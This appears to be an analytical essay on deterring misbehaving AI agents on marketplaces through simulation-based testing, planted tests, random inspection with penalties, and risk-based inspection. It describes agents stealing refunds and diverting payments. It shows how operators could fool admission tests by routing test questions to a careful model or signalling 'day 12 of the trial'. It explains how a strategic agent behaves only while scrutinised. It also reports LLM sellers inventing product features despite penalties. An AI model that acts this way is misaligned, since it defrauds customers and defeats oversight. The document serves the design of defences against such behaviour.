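In that model, the simulation shows exactly what the assistant will do next, whereas tests of an arriving agent show only roughly how often it misbehaves. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) finds that this difference can undo the benefit. In its example, Alice gains $20,000 if a robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. The robot's owner, Bob, can lower its rate of cooperation to about 83%, where Alice only just breaks even by trusting it. She then has no profit to cover the cost of the simulation, so she stops simulating, and trust collapses again.

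A limited form of trust brings it back. Suppose Alice can choose an arrangement that halves the profit but lets the robot steal only $25,000. She will now trust the robot fully only if it cooperates at least 75/85 of the time (about 88%), and Bob earns more under full trust than under the limited arrangement. If simulation is cheap, there is an equilibrium in which Bob mostly supplies a robot that cooperates at that rate, and both profit. On a platform, restricted access could be the fallback that makes testing worth paying for. But the robot must not know how far Alice trusts it, and an agent that can see a $50 limit on its refunds does know.

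### An agent that runs on someone else's computers

All these models of repeated testing require a form of imperfect recall that game theorists call absentmindedness, in which an agent facing a decision cannot tell whether it has faced the same one before. People are rarely that forgetful, but an evaluator can create this condition in software by running a fresh copy of the agent for each task or, as Chen and colleagues point out, by resetting a single agent to its initial state each time.

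A company testing its own model can do either, but a platform usually can do neither, because the operator runs the agent on its own or rented machines and the platform sees only the messages that come back. Google's specification for Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents exchange work, lists as a guiding principle that agents can cooperate without having to share their thoughts, plans or tools. The platform can ask for a fresh copy of the agent for every refund, but it can't check that it got one. Even if the agent forgets, its operator can include the date in its next instructions, or tell it that the first refund reached the accomplice's bank account.

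The agent that takes the admission tests may not be the one that does the work afterwards. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer list this among the limits of their approach, since the other party could hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it. A similar problem already exists with relay services, which resell access to well-known language models to customers who cannot see which model answers them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, audited 28 such services on six platforms and found 7 whose answers were statistically inconsistent with the model they advertised. They warn that a relay can spot recognisable test questions and send only those to the genuine model. An operator could do the same with admission tests, using a careful agent to answer them and another for everything else.

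To get round this, Fang and colleagues ask obscure factual questions that a given model answers the same way each time, often wrongly, but that other models tend to answer differently. The questions look ordinary, and the auditor can keep generating new ones. In controlled trials, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a relay, and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. In simulations, it also caught 95% of relays that substituted another model in only 15% of requests. An audit of a service selling GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models, cost about 67 cents.

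This would help a platform less than the figures suggest. The auditor needs a genuine copy of the advertised model for comparison, and there may not be one for a stranger's agent. The method is also designed to give the same verdict whatever instructions the service has added to the model, so that honest relays pass. An operator could therefore instruct an agent to start stealing without changing its fingerprint. Agents that write code raise similar problems. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) presents its verdicts as behavioural evidence about which model is answering, not as proof of which weights are running. *CertClaim* (2026) finds that existing audits either wrongly flag honest providers that have made permitted changes or miss models derived from the advertised one.

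Cryptography can give firmer evidence of a model's identity if the provider cooperates. Under the scheme in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records intermediate results as the model runs, and the customer recomputes some of them on secure hardware. If the provider had substituted another model, the results wouldn't match. This shows which model processed an input, but an operator could still tell the model it is being tested by adding a line such as "day 12 of the trial" to the input.

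### Hosting the agent

The direct solution is for the platform to run the agent itself. The operator hands over the whole program, the platform saves its initial state, and every task, staged or real, starts from that saved state. The platform can then be sure that the agent it tested is the one doing the work, and that the agent remembers nothing from earlier tasks, as the models require.

Operators will not readily hand over their programs. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) suggest a way for an agent to show that it forgets what it learned without exposing its program. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and it can prove to outsiders which code it is running. An agent inside one could process a task and then delete what it had learned, and the platform could verify that the agent was running a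 program that does this. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements showing a slowdown of at most 7% on recent Nvidia chips. They also note that researchers have broken into such environments by observing side effects, such as the timing of memory access.

The harder problem is that the platform has to keep resetting the agent's memory for as long as it wants the discipline to last. If it resets the agent during the trial and lets it keep its memory afterwards, the agent will know from the first task it remembers that the trial is over. Constant resetting is tolerable for refunds on broken crockery, which are short and much alike. It is a serious handicap for an agent that negotiates with a supplier over several weeks, or that ought to notice when the same customer claims for the same bowl twice. The platform could supply the relevant history with each task, but then it would have to invent equally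 convincing histories for the staged ones. Chen and colleagues suspect a trade-off in which the more valuable a task is, the harder it may be to simulate and to judge.

Hosting is also much less effective if the agent can reach the outside world. Many agents are small programs that rely on a model on another company's servers to do their reasoning, so the platform wouldn't be hosting the part that makes decisions. An agent that uses an outside price feed could get the date from it, or a signal from whoever has taken over the agent. Blocking these connections would make the tests more trustworthy but the agent less useful. Hosting therefore looks most practical for narrow, self-contained jobs, such as sorting complaints, and least practical for agents that shop and bargain for people.

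### Planting tests in ordinary work

A platform can also create uncertainty without touching the agent's memory. It admits the agent and then, at random, mixes staged tasks into its normal workload, much as a chain of shops sends in mystery customers. The agent may remember everything it has ever done and still not know whether the next broken bowl is real. (Chen and colleagues show that an evaluator with commitment can get a similar effect before admission by making the number of tests unpredictable.)

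Realism is also easier to achieve here because the agent is already working in the live marketplace. The platform has to fake only one customer and one claim, and it can let the refund go through to an account it controls. The staged claims should look ordinary, and the platform should be able to keep producing new ones, which are the same qualities Fang and colleagues look for in test questions. Planted tests can also catch an agent that an attacker hijacks a month after admission.

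However, a dishonest agent can steal from real customers until it is caught. If one refund request in 100 is staged, an agent that steals at every opportunity will steal 99 times on average before a staged request catches it. At $30 each, that comes to $2,970. An honest agent earning 30 cents a refund would have to handle 9,900 real requests to make as much. Staging one request in 20 cuts the thief's expected takings to $570, which an honest agent would earn from 1,900 real requests.

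Planted tests therefore restrain an agent whose operator expects a long and profitable stay. An operator that plans to leave after a few hundred refunds would lose too little future income for the threat of expulsion to deter it, so the platform would need something else to take away.

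## The case for random inspection backed by penalties

An operator that plans to steal for a few weeks and then leave has little reason to fear expulsion, but it may fear losing money. Advocates of deterrence therefore argue that a platform need not find out which agents are bad, as long as breaking the rules loses money on average. The platform inspects a random share of the real work each agent has completed and penalizes any violation it finds.

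An agent may recognise a staged refund as a test, but random inspection avoids this problem because it examines real refunds the agent has already handled. The agent can know the full policy and the odds of inspection, provided it can't predict which of its actions the platform will examine. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits for the same reason.

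### Ticket inspectors in Munich

Avenhaus illustrates the basic game with ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger either buys a ticket or dodges the fare, and the transport authority either checks that passenger or doesn't. A dodger who is checked pays a fine instead of the fare. Each check costs the authority money, but less than the fine.

| | Passenger buys a ticket | Passenger dodges the fare |
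|---|---|---|
| Authority checks | Authority gets the fare minus the cost of the check; passenger pays the fare | Authority gets the fine minus the cost of the check; passenger pays the fine |
| Authority doesn't check | Authority gets the fare; passenger pays the fare | Authority gets nothing; passenger pays nothing |

No cell of this table is stable, so both sides have to randomise, and each side's equilibrium rate is the one that leaves the other side indifferent. A ticket costs the passenger the fare for certain. Dodging costs the fine multiplied by the chance of a check. These are equal when

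chance of a check = fare ÷ fine.

The authority compares the cost of a check with what the check brings in, which is the fine multiplied by the share of passengers who dodge. These are equal when

share of passengers who dodge = cost of a check ÷ fine.

Suppose the fare is €3, the fine €60 and the cost of a check €1.50. The authority then checks 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers dodge. The authority would cut back its checks if fewer passengers dodged, because the checks would lose money, and it would profit from hiring more inspectors if more dodged. Dodgers and other passengers both pay an average of €3 a trip, because the dodgers' fines cancel out the fares they save.

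Avenhaus could compare the model with practice because the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in July 1997 a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. This conflicts with the model, in which fines exactly cover the cost of the checks at equilibrium. The frequency of checks in Munich was close to the fare divided by the fine, as the model requires, so the inspectors must have been finding fare dodgers at only about half the predicted rate. Revenue from fines is still a poor measure of an inspector's worth, since an authority that checked everyone would collect every fare and no fines.

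Avenhaus suggests two reasons. The checks weren't random, because habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors and got away before being checked. The inspectors also took too little account of differences in how often, when and for how long passengers travel. Passengers who own a monthly pass but leave it at home make no significant difference to the result. Avenhaus deliberately leaves morality out of the model, but some people buy a ticket whatever the odds, and their honesty would produce the same shortfall. The takings alone therefore can't show whether passengers are honest or good at avoiding inspectors.

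A platform can inspect records after the event, so agents don't see an inspection coming the way passengers see an inspector board a tram. The platform loses this advantage if agents can tell what is being inspected, for instance because payments chosen for inspection take a day longer to clear.

### How much detection makes honesty pay

A transport authority can live with some fare dodging, but an arms control treaty is meant to prevent violations altogether. For that case Avenhaus asks when a state would rather comply. Set the state's payoff from compliance at zero. An undetected violation gains it d, and a detected one costs it b. If D is the detection probability, a violation is worth

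(1 − D) × d − D × b

on average. This is negative, so that compliance is the better choice, when

D > d ÷ (b + d).

The same condition applies to the ticket game. Compared with buying a ticket, a dodger saves the fare if undetected and loses the fine minus the fare if caught, so the formula gives the fare divided by the fine.

Suppose the marketplace also lets agents pay suppliers, and an agent could divert a payment of $10,000 to an accomplice. If the marketplace finds out, it reverses the payment and the operator loses a further $40,000. For diversion to lose money on average, the chance of detection must exceed 10,000 ÷ 50,000, or 20%. At exactly 20%, the agent's side has a four in five chance of gaining $10,000 and a one in five chance of losing $40,000, so its expected gain is zero.

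A diversion is less likely to be detected than inspected, because an inspector can examine a diverted payment and miss the problem. If inspectors catch half of the diversions they examine, the marketplace has to examine more than 40% of payments to detect more than 20% of diversions.

| Penalty for diverting $10,000 | Detection probability must exceed | Share of payments to inspect if a check finds half of diversions |
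|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 67% | Impossible |
| $20,000 | 33% | 67% |
| $40,000 | 20% | 40% |
| $90,000 | 10% | 20% |
| $190,000 | 5% | 10% |

The top row is impossible because inspecting every payment would still find only half of the diversions. Well-hidden harm causes the same trouble at higher penalties. If a check finds only one diversion in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain even when the marketplace inspects everything. (How many actions a platform must examine to reach a given detection probability is a separate calculation.)

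The detection rate needed to deter an agent depends only on the ratio of penalty to gain, so a platform that keeps the penalty fixed while the stakes grow will lose its deterrent. A $40,000 penalty deters the diversion of a $10,000 payment at 20% detection, but a $160,000 payment would need 80%. The marketplace could scale the penalty with the payment or cap the payments an agent can make.

The ratio is hard to estimate. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that in many applications the inspected party's gains and losses can be quantified only very roughly, or not at all. But in many of their models of inspection timing, the schedule that works best against a violator also sustains compliance when the penalty is large enough, so an inspector can follow it without knowing whether the penalty is large enough. The marketplace can estimate a violator's gain more easily than a nuclear inspectorate can, at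 least where an agent could steal money. The value of stolen customer data will be harder to estimate.

### False alarms

An honest agent's payoff is zero only if the platform never accuses it wrongly. Suppose it faces a false alarm with probability α, and each false alarm costs its operator h. Honesty is then worth −hα, and Avenhaus's condition becomes

D > (d + hα) ÷ (b + d).

False accusations make honesty pay less, so the marketplace has to make dishonesty pay less too. It can't do this simply by inspecting more, because more inspections also produce more false accusations. Suppose that 10% of inspections of honest payments end in an accusation, and that each accusation costs the operator $20,000 in lost business while the marketplace resolves it. The marketplace then has to inspect about 43.5% of payments instead of 40%.

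That is a small increase, but at that rate an honest operator would lose about $870 on average for every $10,000 payment its agent made. Deterrence would work, but honest operators would probably take their agents elsewhere. The arms control model leaves this out because the inspected state has already signed the treaty and can only choose whether to comply.

False alarms also give the inspector a reason to stop looking. Avenhaus considers an inspector whose checks are free except for the trouble of false alarms. If the inspected state always complied, every alarm would be false, so the inspector would do better to stop checking. Some violation therefore remains at equilibrium, as it does when inspections cost money. Suppose a false alarm costs the marketplace $500, detecting a diversion saves it $10,000, and its check finds half of diversions and wrongly flags 5% of honest payments. Agents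 would then divert about 0.5% of payments, or about 1% if the check wrongly flagged 10% of honest payments.

One remedy is to ignore suspicion below a set level. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings for competing sellers. The platform couldn't check the listings and saw only complaints, and about 5% of satisfied customers complained by mistake. Honest sellers lost 9% of their sales when penalties were proportional to complaints, and 4% under two established formulas for seller reputation. They lost nothing when the platform ignored complaint rates up to 7.5%. A seller could in principle lie just little enough to stay under that limit, but the researchers calculate that this would do little harm unless complaints became nearly indistinguishable from noise.

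Another option is to reduce what a false alarm costs an honest operator. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes responses that escalate with the strength of the evidence, from closer scrutiny after a weak flag, to restrictions after a stronger finding, to sanctions only when confidence is high. If an accusation first led to a short delay that cost the operator $1,000, the honest operator's average loss would fall from $870 to about $40 a payment, and the marketplace could go back to inspecting little more than 40%.

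### Announcing the policy and keeping to it

A platform that knows how often it needs to inspect may still inspect less often. Suppose an inspection costs the marketplace $100, a missed diversion costs it $12,000, and a caught one costs it $2,000. Penalties go to a fund for victims, so the marketplace earns nothing from them. Inspecting a crooked payment catches the diversion half the time, which saves $5,000 on average. Ignoring false alarms, an inspection is therefore worth $100 only if at least 2% of payments are crooked. When agents divert less than that, the marketplace saves money by not inspecting. At equilibrium, agents divert 2% of payments, and the marketplace loses an average of $240 per payment.

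Raising the penalty doesn't reduce the marketplace's losses. At $90,000 instead of $40,000, the marketplace can keep agents indifferent by inspecting 20% of payments instead of 40%. But its own costs and gains from inspecting haven't changed, so agents still divert 2% and it still loses $240 per payment. The equilibrium crime rate depends on the inspector's costs and rewards, not on the criminal's gain or the penalty. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes this as the central paradox of law enforcement. Munich's fare dodgers are an exception only because the authority keeps the fine, so a larger fine makes checks more profitable and dodging rarer. A marketplace that kept the penalties would also have more reason to inspect, but it would have a reason to find violations that never happened.

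Ishikawa and Fontanari find that penalties can affect crime once they drop the assumption that everyone calculates an equilibrium. In their model, citizens and inspectors copy peers who are doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection levels cycle endlessly. In smaller ones, one kind of behaviour eventually disappears by chance, and high penalties make it more likely to be crime. Oddly, penalties barely above the gain from crime also make this more likely, while intermediate penalties work worst. But when inspectors are very few compared with citizens, the size of the penalty again makes no difference. A platform with a handful of inspectors and a million agents looks more like that case.

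The other solution is for the inspector to commit to its inspection probabilities. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, let the inspector announce them in advance. The inspected party can't announce in turn that it intends to cheat, because it has promised to obey. An operator that has accepted a platform's terms is in the same position.

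*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives a short proof that the inspector benefits from announcing its inspection rate and committing to it. At the equilibrium rate, the inspected party is indifferent between complying and violating. If the inspector commits to a slightly higher rate, compliance is strictly better, so the inspected party always complies. The increase can be arbitrarily small, so in the limit the inspector commits to the rate it was already using. The inspector then avoids the losses that violations were causing, and the inspected party is no worse off than before.

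In the marketplace, this means announcing that it will inspect just over 40% of payments no matter what happens. Diversions stop, and the only remaining cost is inspection, at 40% of $100, or $40 a payment instead of $240. A heavier penalty now helps too. If the penalty is $90,000, the marketplace can commit to inspecting 20% of payments and spend an average of $20 a payment.

Committing to an inspection rate in advance doesn't always make the inspector more money. The Munich authority could end fare dodging by announcing checks on just over 5% of passengers, but with the figures above it would still clear about €2.92 a passenger, because fines had been making up for the missing fares. The marketplace does gain from commitment, because no penalty compensates it for the damage a diversion does.

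The announcement must also be believable. Maschler's successors imagine a roulette wheel, verifiable by both sides, that determines in each period whether the inspector inspects. The marketplace could select payments for inspection using a public source of random numbers, drawn after each payment, and let an outside auditor confirm that it inspected the selected payments.

A random inspection scheme should commit to a rate of inspection rather than a fixed number of inspections that agents can watch run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* analyses an inspector with a set number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods, where the inspected party sees each one happen. The inspected party complies while any inspections remain. Once they run out, it violates in every period left, up to the number of violations it had planned.

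Avenhaus applies the same idea to the strictness of a check. A stricter check detects more violations but also raises more false alarms, so the inspector should announce the mildest setting at which honesty is still the better choice. Suppose the marketplace screens every payment automatically, and the share of diversions it detects is the square root of its false-alarm rate, so a 4% false-alarm rate would give 20% detection. If a false alarm again costs an honest operator $20,000, the right setting has a false-alarm rate of about 4.8% and detects about 22% of diversions. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, reach the same condition for tests that run over several stages, provided the timing of an alarm doesn't matter to either side. They add that several international safeguards systems already announce their procedures in advance.

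Arms control officials have objected that models of this kind assume a state may break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is an equilibrium requires working out what a state would gain by breaking the treaty. The same reply could be given to an honest operator that resents random inspection.

### The same game between two language models

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to training. It builds on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. In the paper, one model, the solver, answers a question, and a second model, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer. Ordinary training can reward the solver for an answer that is persuasive but wrong, and this extra reward corresponds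 to the gain from an offence.

The equilibrium has the same form as in the ticket game. The auditor challenges with a probability equal to

temptation ÷ (solver's reward for a good verdict − its reward for a bad one),

and the solver behaves well with a probability equal to

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

If the temptation is 2 and the gap between good and bad verdicts is 10, the auditor challenges 20% of answers. If the auditor gains 10 for each catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses a further 2 for each false alarm, the solver behaves well 75% of the time. Doubling the gap, which amounts to punishing bad answers more heavily, halves the audits to 10% of answers but leaves the solver at 75%. The heavier punishment makes bad answers rarer at first, but the auditor then finds less to catch, and training teaches it to challenge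 less often.

Agarwal and colleagues also point out that training generally does not settle into this equilibrium, so they let the rewards change as the two models learn. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models on it for a while, measures the result and picks again, gradually favouring the sets that have worked.

The researchers tried this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the solver, either wrote a program or declined. The other, the auditor, either let the program pass or wrote one test that it expected the program to fail. The researchers counted every wrong program the solver submitted as a hallucination. During training, hallucinations fell from 62% to 29% of all attempts. Three alternatives, two with fixed rewards and one that trained the solver alone, ended at about 60%. The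 final hallucination rate was 52% lower than that of the best alternative.

On a separate set of 400 problems, the model hallucinated on 57%, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions, a relative reduction of 32%. Some of the improvement came from the model declining to answer far more often. It solved fewer problems overall than that fixed-reward version, but it was right more often when it did answer. Each method had only one training run, so part of the difference could be luck.

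Agarwal and colleagues trained both models, setting their rewards and adjusting their weights after every batch. A platform can't do either to an arriving agent. The experiment bears on admission in a narrower way, because its effect doesn't depend on the solver reasoning about punishment. The researchers use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely. Penalties could work on arriving agents in the same indirect way if operators retrained or replaced agents that cost them money, but that would take weeks or months, and the agent that committed the violation might never change.

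### An opponent that weighs costs and has something to lose

Deterrence works only if someone on the agent's side compares the gain from misbehaving with the expected penalty. Language models may not make this comparison at all, even when the penalty falls on the business they are running.

Yang and colleagues tested this in their simulated market. Their sellers ran on four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, all well behind the current ones. The models invented product features to win sales, and telling them to be honest made little difference. Complaints lowered a seller's rating, which reduced its sales, but this penalty alone barely changed how much the models invented. Their behaviour changed only when the researchers added a short note after a drop in the rating. The note didn't mention honesty, but suggested that the seller watch its rating and sales and reconsider whatever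 might have hurt them. When the note stayed in the seller's memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect.

Telling the models about the penalty only partly worked. A warning in the instructions that lying would damage the seller's reputation cut the rate of invented features to below 50% for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but the rate stayed above 70% for the other two models. In another trial, the instructions explained in every round how inventing features led to complaints and lost sales. The models often mentioned this in their reasoning but still invented about half of the features they added.

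This is a problem for inspector leadership, since an announced policy can only influence a party that acts on it. Current models may act on it more readily, but a platform shouldn't assume they will. The platform can still influence the operator. An operator that stands to lose $40,000 has good reason to add a note like the one in the experiment, or to choose an agent that doesn't need one.

Deterrence also depends on the violator having something to lose. If b is zero, the formula requires a detection probability above 100%, which is impossible. A thief who has hijacked an honest operator's agent has nothing to lose, and neither does an operator that can return under another name. Whether a platform can make the right party pay is a separate question. A misaligned agent's gain may have nothing to do with money, and then the marketplace can't tell whether any penalty is large enough.

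Random inspection still limits how much such agents can take. With a 20% detection probability, an agent that diverts every payment steals four on average before an inspection catches it, for a total of $40,000. This total equals the penalty, as it always does at the minimum detection probability, because theft breaks even there. A marketplace that held the penalty as a deposit from the start could therefore cover its expected losses on the stolen payments, even from an agent it had failed to deter.

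## The case for inspecting by risk and record

Under random inspection at a single rate, an agent that has handled refunds honestly for a year gets the same scrutiny as one that arrived this morning. Border agencies often inspect more where a missed violation would do more harm, and less where an importer has built up a clean record. Advocates of using this approach on platforms argue that reliable agents would face fewer delays and false alarms, and that inspectors would have more time for other agents.

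### How border agencies ration inspections

Plant-health inspectors look for pests in shipments that are often too large to examine in full. The IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international standard, covers the settings that determine how many items they inspect. The level of detection is the smallest share of infested items that an inspection should find, and the confidence level is the chance of detecting an infestation at that level.

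EPPO's *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006), a standard for Europe and the Mediterranean, gives common values for the confidence level and the level of infestation to be detected. For fruit and vegetables, inspectors aim for 80% to 95% confidence of detecting an infestation of 5% to 10%. For plants meant for planting, they aim for 99% confidence of detecting an infestation that is usually below 1%. In a shipment of 10,000 items, inspectors need to sample 59 for 95% confidence of detecting a 5% infestation, and 878 for 99% confidence of detecting a 0.5% infestation.

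EPPO also allows less frequent inspection when earlier shipments from the same origin suggest that the next one will comply. This is statistically sound. According to the FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling*, inspectors who use past results as a prior probability may need considerably smaller samples. The reduction is justified only if the next shipment resembles the earlier ones.

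Australia has automated the idea. Under the scheme described in the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)*, an importer must pass a set number of checks in a row. A computer then selects its goods for checking at random, at a reduced rate, until it fails a check and goes back to 100%. The department sets both numbers according to the risks of each type of import and reviews them regularly. An earlier version of the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's page listed them by product:

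| Product | Passes needed in a row | Chance of inspection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dried apricots | 3 | 5% |
| Dried dates | 10 | 10% |
| Fresh cherries from the United States | 5 | 25% |
| Fresh avocados from New Zealand | 8 | 40% |
| Fresh cherries from New Zealand | 5 | 50% |

Ransom (2017), in *Australian Experience RBS*, reported that the scheme covered 24 types of import and had reduced inspections of low-risk plant products by 11,608 that year. It now covers more than 80. Ransom's figure measures the work saved, so it can't show whether more pests were getting through.

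Customs authorities apply similar thinking to whole companies. Two trusted-trader programmes, the European Union's Authorised Economic Operator programme and the American Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, offer fewer examinations to companies that let officials review their security. Officials therefore consider how a company works as well as how its past shipments turned out.

### Ten passes, then one inspection in ten

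The Australian scheme is a continuous sampling plan, as ABARES's *An analytical framework for the design and analysis of continuous sampling plans* confirms. Barnes, in *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk*, traces the simplest border versions to a 1943 paper by Dodge, who worked on factory quality control. In these versions, the inspector examines every item until i in a row have passed, then a random fraction f of later items, and returns to full inspection after a failure.

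The marketplace could adopt the numbers for dried dates, with i = 10 and f = 0.1. Suppose that an agent with a bug gets a share p of its refunds wrong, at random, and that inspections always find the error. On average, full inspection then lasts for

(1 − (1 − p)^i) ÷ (p × (1 − p)^i)

refunds, and the period of reduced inspection lasts for 1 ÷ (f × p). If p is 10%, that makes about 19 refunds under full inspection, followed by 100 of which the marketplace inspects 10. Overall it inspects about 24% of the agent's refunds.

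A strategic agent handles ten refunds honestly, then steals on every refund until an inspection finds a theft. If each refund has a 10% chance of inspection, the agent steals ten times on average, and the marketplace catches only the last theft. The agent then behaves for another ten refunds and starts stealing again.

| Agent | Share of refunds inspected | Undetected violations as a share of all refunds |
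|---|---|---|
| Faulty, 1% of refunds wrong | 11% | 0.9% |
| Faulty, 10% wrong | 24% | 7.6% |
| Faulty, 20% wrong | 51% | 9.8% |
| Faulty, 50% wrong | 99% | 0.4% |
| Strategic | 55% | 45% |

The plan works well against faults because a worse agent faces more inspections, which keeps undetected errors to about 10% of refunds or less, whatever the error rate. That limit does not hold against the strategic agent. The marketplace inspects more than half of the refunds and still loses 45% of them, because it does most of its inspecting while the agent is behaving well.

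Returning to full inspection after a failure reduces the number of thefts, since an agent that always faced a 10% chance of inspection could steal successfully in 90% of its refunds. But it gives the agent little extra reason to be honest. With the earlier figures of $30 for a theft and 30 cents for an honest refund, theft is more profitable unless the penalty exceeds $267, the same threshold as under a constant 10% rate. This is because the ten refunds that the agent must handle honestly after a failure still earn it 30 cents each.

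Full inspection deters only if inspections burden the operator. If each one cost the operator $3 in delays, ten refunds under full inspection would cost it $27 more than ten under reduced inspection, and the necessary penalty would fall to $240. The marketplace could instead spread the same inspections evenly by checking 55% of all refunds at random. A penalty of about $24 would then be enough, but honest agents would face more than five times as many inspections as they do under the plan after qualifying.

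### Importers that relax after qualifying

Importers could exploit the plan in the same way. Rossiter and Hester, in *Designing Biosecurity Inspection Regimes to Account for Stakeholder Incentives*, simulated an importer that brings in 2,000 consignments over 20 years. The importer can invest once in equipment that permanently reduces contamination, and can choose how much effort to put into cleaning during full inspection and afterwards. The regulator announces its rule first, and the importer then does whatever is most profitable.

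When qualifying brought a low inspection rate, the importer cleaned carefully until it qualified and then cut its effort, often to zero. The best rule Rossiter and Hester tried in their main case required 14 passes and inspected 50% of consignments after that. Both numbers were the strictest they tested, so a stricter rule might have done better. When the permanent equipment was cheap, the importer relied on it more and cheated less, and the best inspection rate after qualification fell to 30%.

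When inspections cost the importer little, inspecting everything beat every other plan that Rossiter and Hester tried, for the same reason that applies to the refund agent. It also did so when contamination that got through cost society at least 48 times as much as an inspection. With the marketplace's earlier figures, missing a diverted $10,000 payment costs 120 times as much as inspecting one, which suggests inspecting everything there too, although the threshold of 48 depends on the costs that Rossiter and Hester assumed for their importer.

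They also describe a more lenient plan, which Australia was using at the time. After one failure, the inspector checks the next four consignments and then goes back to the reduced rate. Full inspection returns only if another consignment fails within a set number of inspections. This spares an honest importer with one bad shipment from full inspection, but with i = 10 and f = 0.1 it would let the strategic refund agent steal in 53% of its refunds instead of 45%.

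Most of the Australian rates in the table are far more lenient than the best rules in the simulations. They may still be right, because the scheme covers selected products and the simulated costs are illustrative. But *CBIS/CSP sensitivity* (2020) found that the department had chosen its numbers by running simulations on past data, without considering how the rules related to the risks of each type of import. Data collected while importers expect frequent inspections are a poor guide to how they will behave when they expect fewer.

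The distinction between equipment and effort matters for agents too. An operator might build its agent so that the software matches every refund to a real order before paying it. A run of clean inspections is good evidence that this check works, and the check works the same way when inspections become rare. But those inspections are much weaker evidence about anything the agent decides afresh each time.

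### Small fines and a stricter group

Firms often obey pollution rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small, which looks encouraging for a platform with weak penalties. Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988, and *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) restates and extends it. The regulator divides firms into a relaxed group and a strict one. It moves a firm to the strict group after finding a violation and may move the firm back after a clean inspection.

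Suppose the marketplace requires operators to verify customers' complaints before refunding them. Verifying costs one operator $300 a week, and the marketplace can fine it at most $100. In the relaxed group, the marketplace inspects in 5% of weeks and moves violators to the strict group without fining them. In the strict group, it inspects in 50% of weeks, fines violators $100 and returns everyone who passes to the relaxed group.

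An operator in the strict group that ignores the rule pays an average of $50 a week in fines, far less than the $300 it would spend on compliance. But a week of compliance also brings a 50% chance of release. After release, the operator can ignore the rule for an average of 20 weeks before an inspection sends it back, saving $50 a week in expected fines. Release is therefore worth $1,000, and a 50% chance of it is worth $500. If the operator cares as much about future weeks as about the present one, it will comply in the strict group at any cost up to $550 a week, even though the largest possible fine is $100.

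The weakness is that the operator complies only in the strict group. It spends about 2 weeks there for every 20 in the relaxed group, so it obeys the rule 9% of the time. The marketplace could keep it in the strict group longer by releasing only one in five of those that pass. If the operator still complied there, it would obey the rule a third of the time. But complying would then be worthwhile only if it cost at most $150 a week, and this operator would stop altogether because its costs are higher.

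Friesen shows that the arrangement has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance, because the threat of the strict group has no effect on a firm that always complies. For partial compliance, Friesen finds a version that needs fewer inspections, in which the regulator doesn't inspect the relaxed group at all and moves firms into the strict group at random. If the marketplace moved 5% of its relaxed operators this way each week, it would need half as many inspections and the incentives in the example would stay the same.

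It isn't clear how closely people or firms follow this logic. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) found in a laboratory experiment that compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, and attributed the difference to limits on how well people optimise. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation of the puzzle, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency tolerates some violations to secure more compliance elsewhere. High compliance with small fines is therefore not in itself evidence that the threat of a stricter group causes it.

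A marketplace could reasonably use a strict group and a relaxed group for rules where partial compliance is worth having, such as keeping good records of complaints. The two groups would be a poor way to deal with theft, because an operator that behaves in the strict group and breaks the rules in the relaxed one is practising strategic evasion, and the marketplace would be rewarding that evasion with leniency.

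### Why suspicion should count for less than it seems

A platform with a risk score for each agent also has to decide how closely its inspections should follow the scores. Press shows in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* that if one agent has nine times the risk of another, inspecting it three times as often is more efficient than inspecting it nine times as often.

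Press considers a checkpoint, such as one at an airport, that is looking for a single offender. Person i is the offender with probability p, and each search falls on person i with probability q. Staff don't keep track of whom they have already searched. If person i is the offender, finding them takes 1/q searches on average, so the overall average is the sum of p/q over everyone. Under strict profiling, q equals p, so every term is 1 and the average is the number of people. This is no better than choosing at random, because staff keep searching the same innocent people. The sum is smallest when q is proportional to the square root of p.

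Suppose one of 1,000 agents is a thief, and ten of the agents are each 100 times as likely to be the thief as any of the others. Those ten account for about half of the total risk. If inspectors choose agents in proportion to risk, about half of all inspections go to the ten, and finding the thief takes 1,000 inspections on average, the same as giving every agent an equal chance of inspection. If they choose in proportion to the square root of risk, about 9% of inspections go to the ten, and the average falls to 597.

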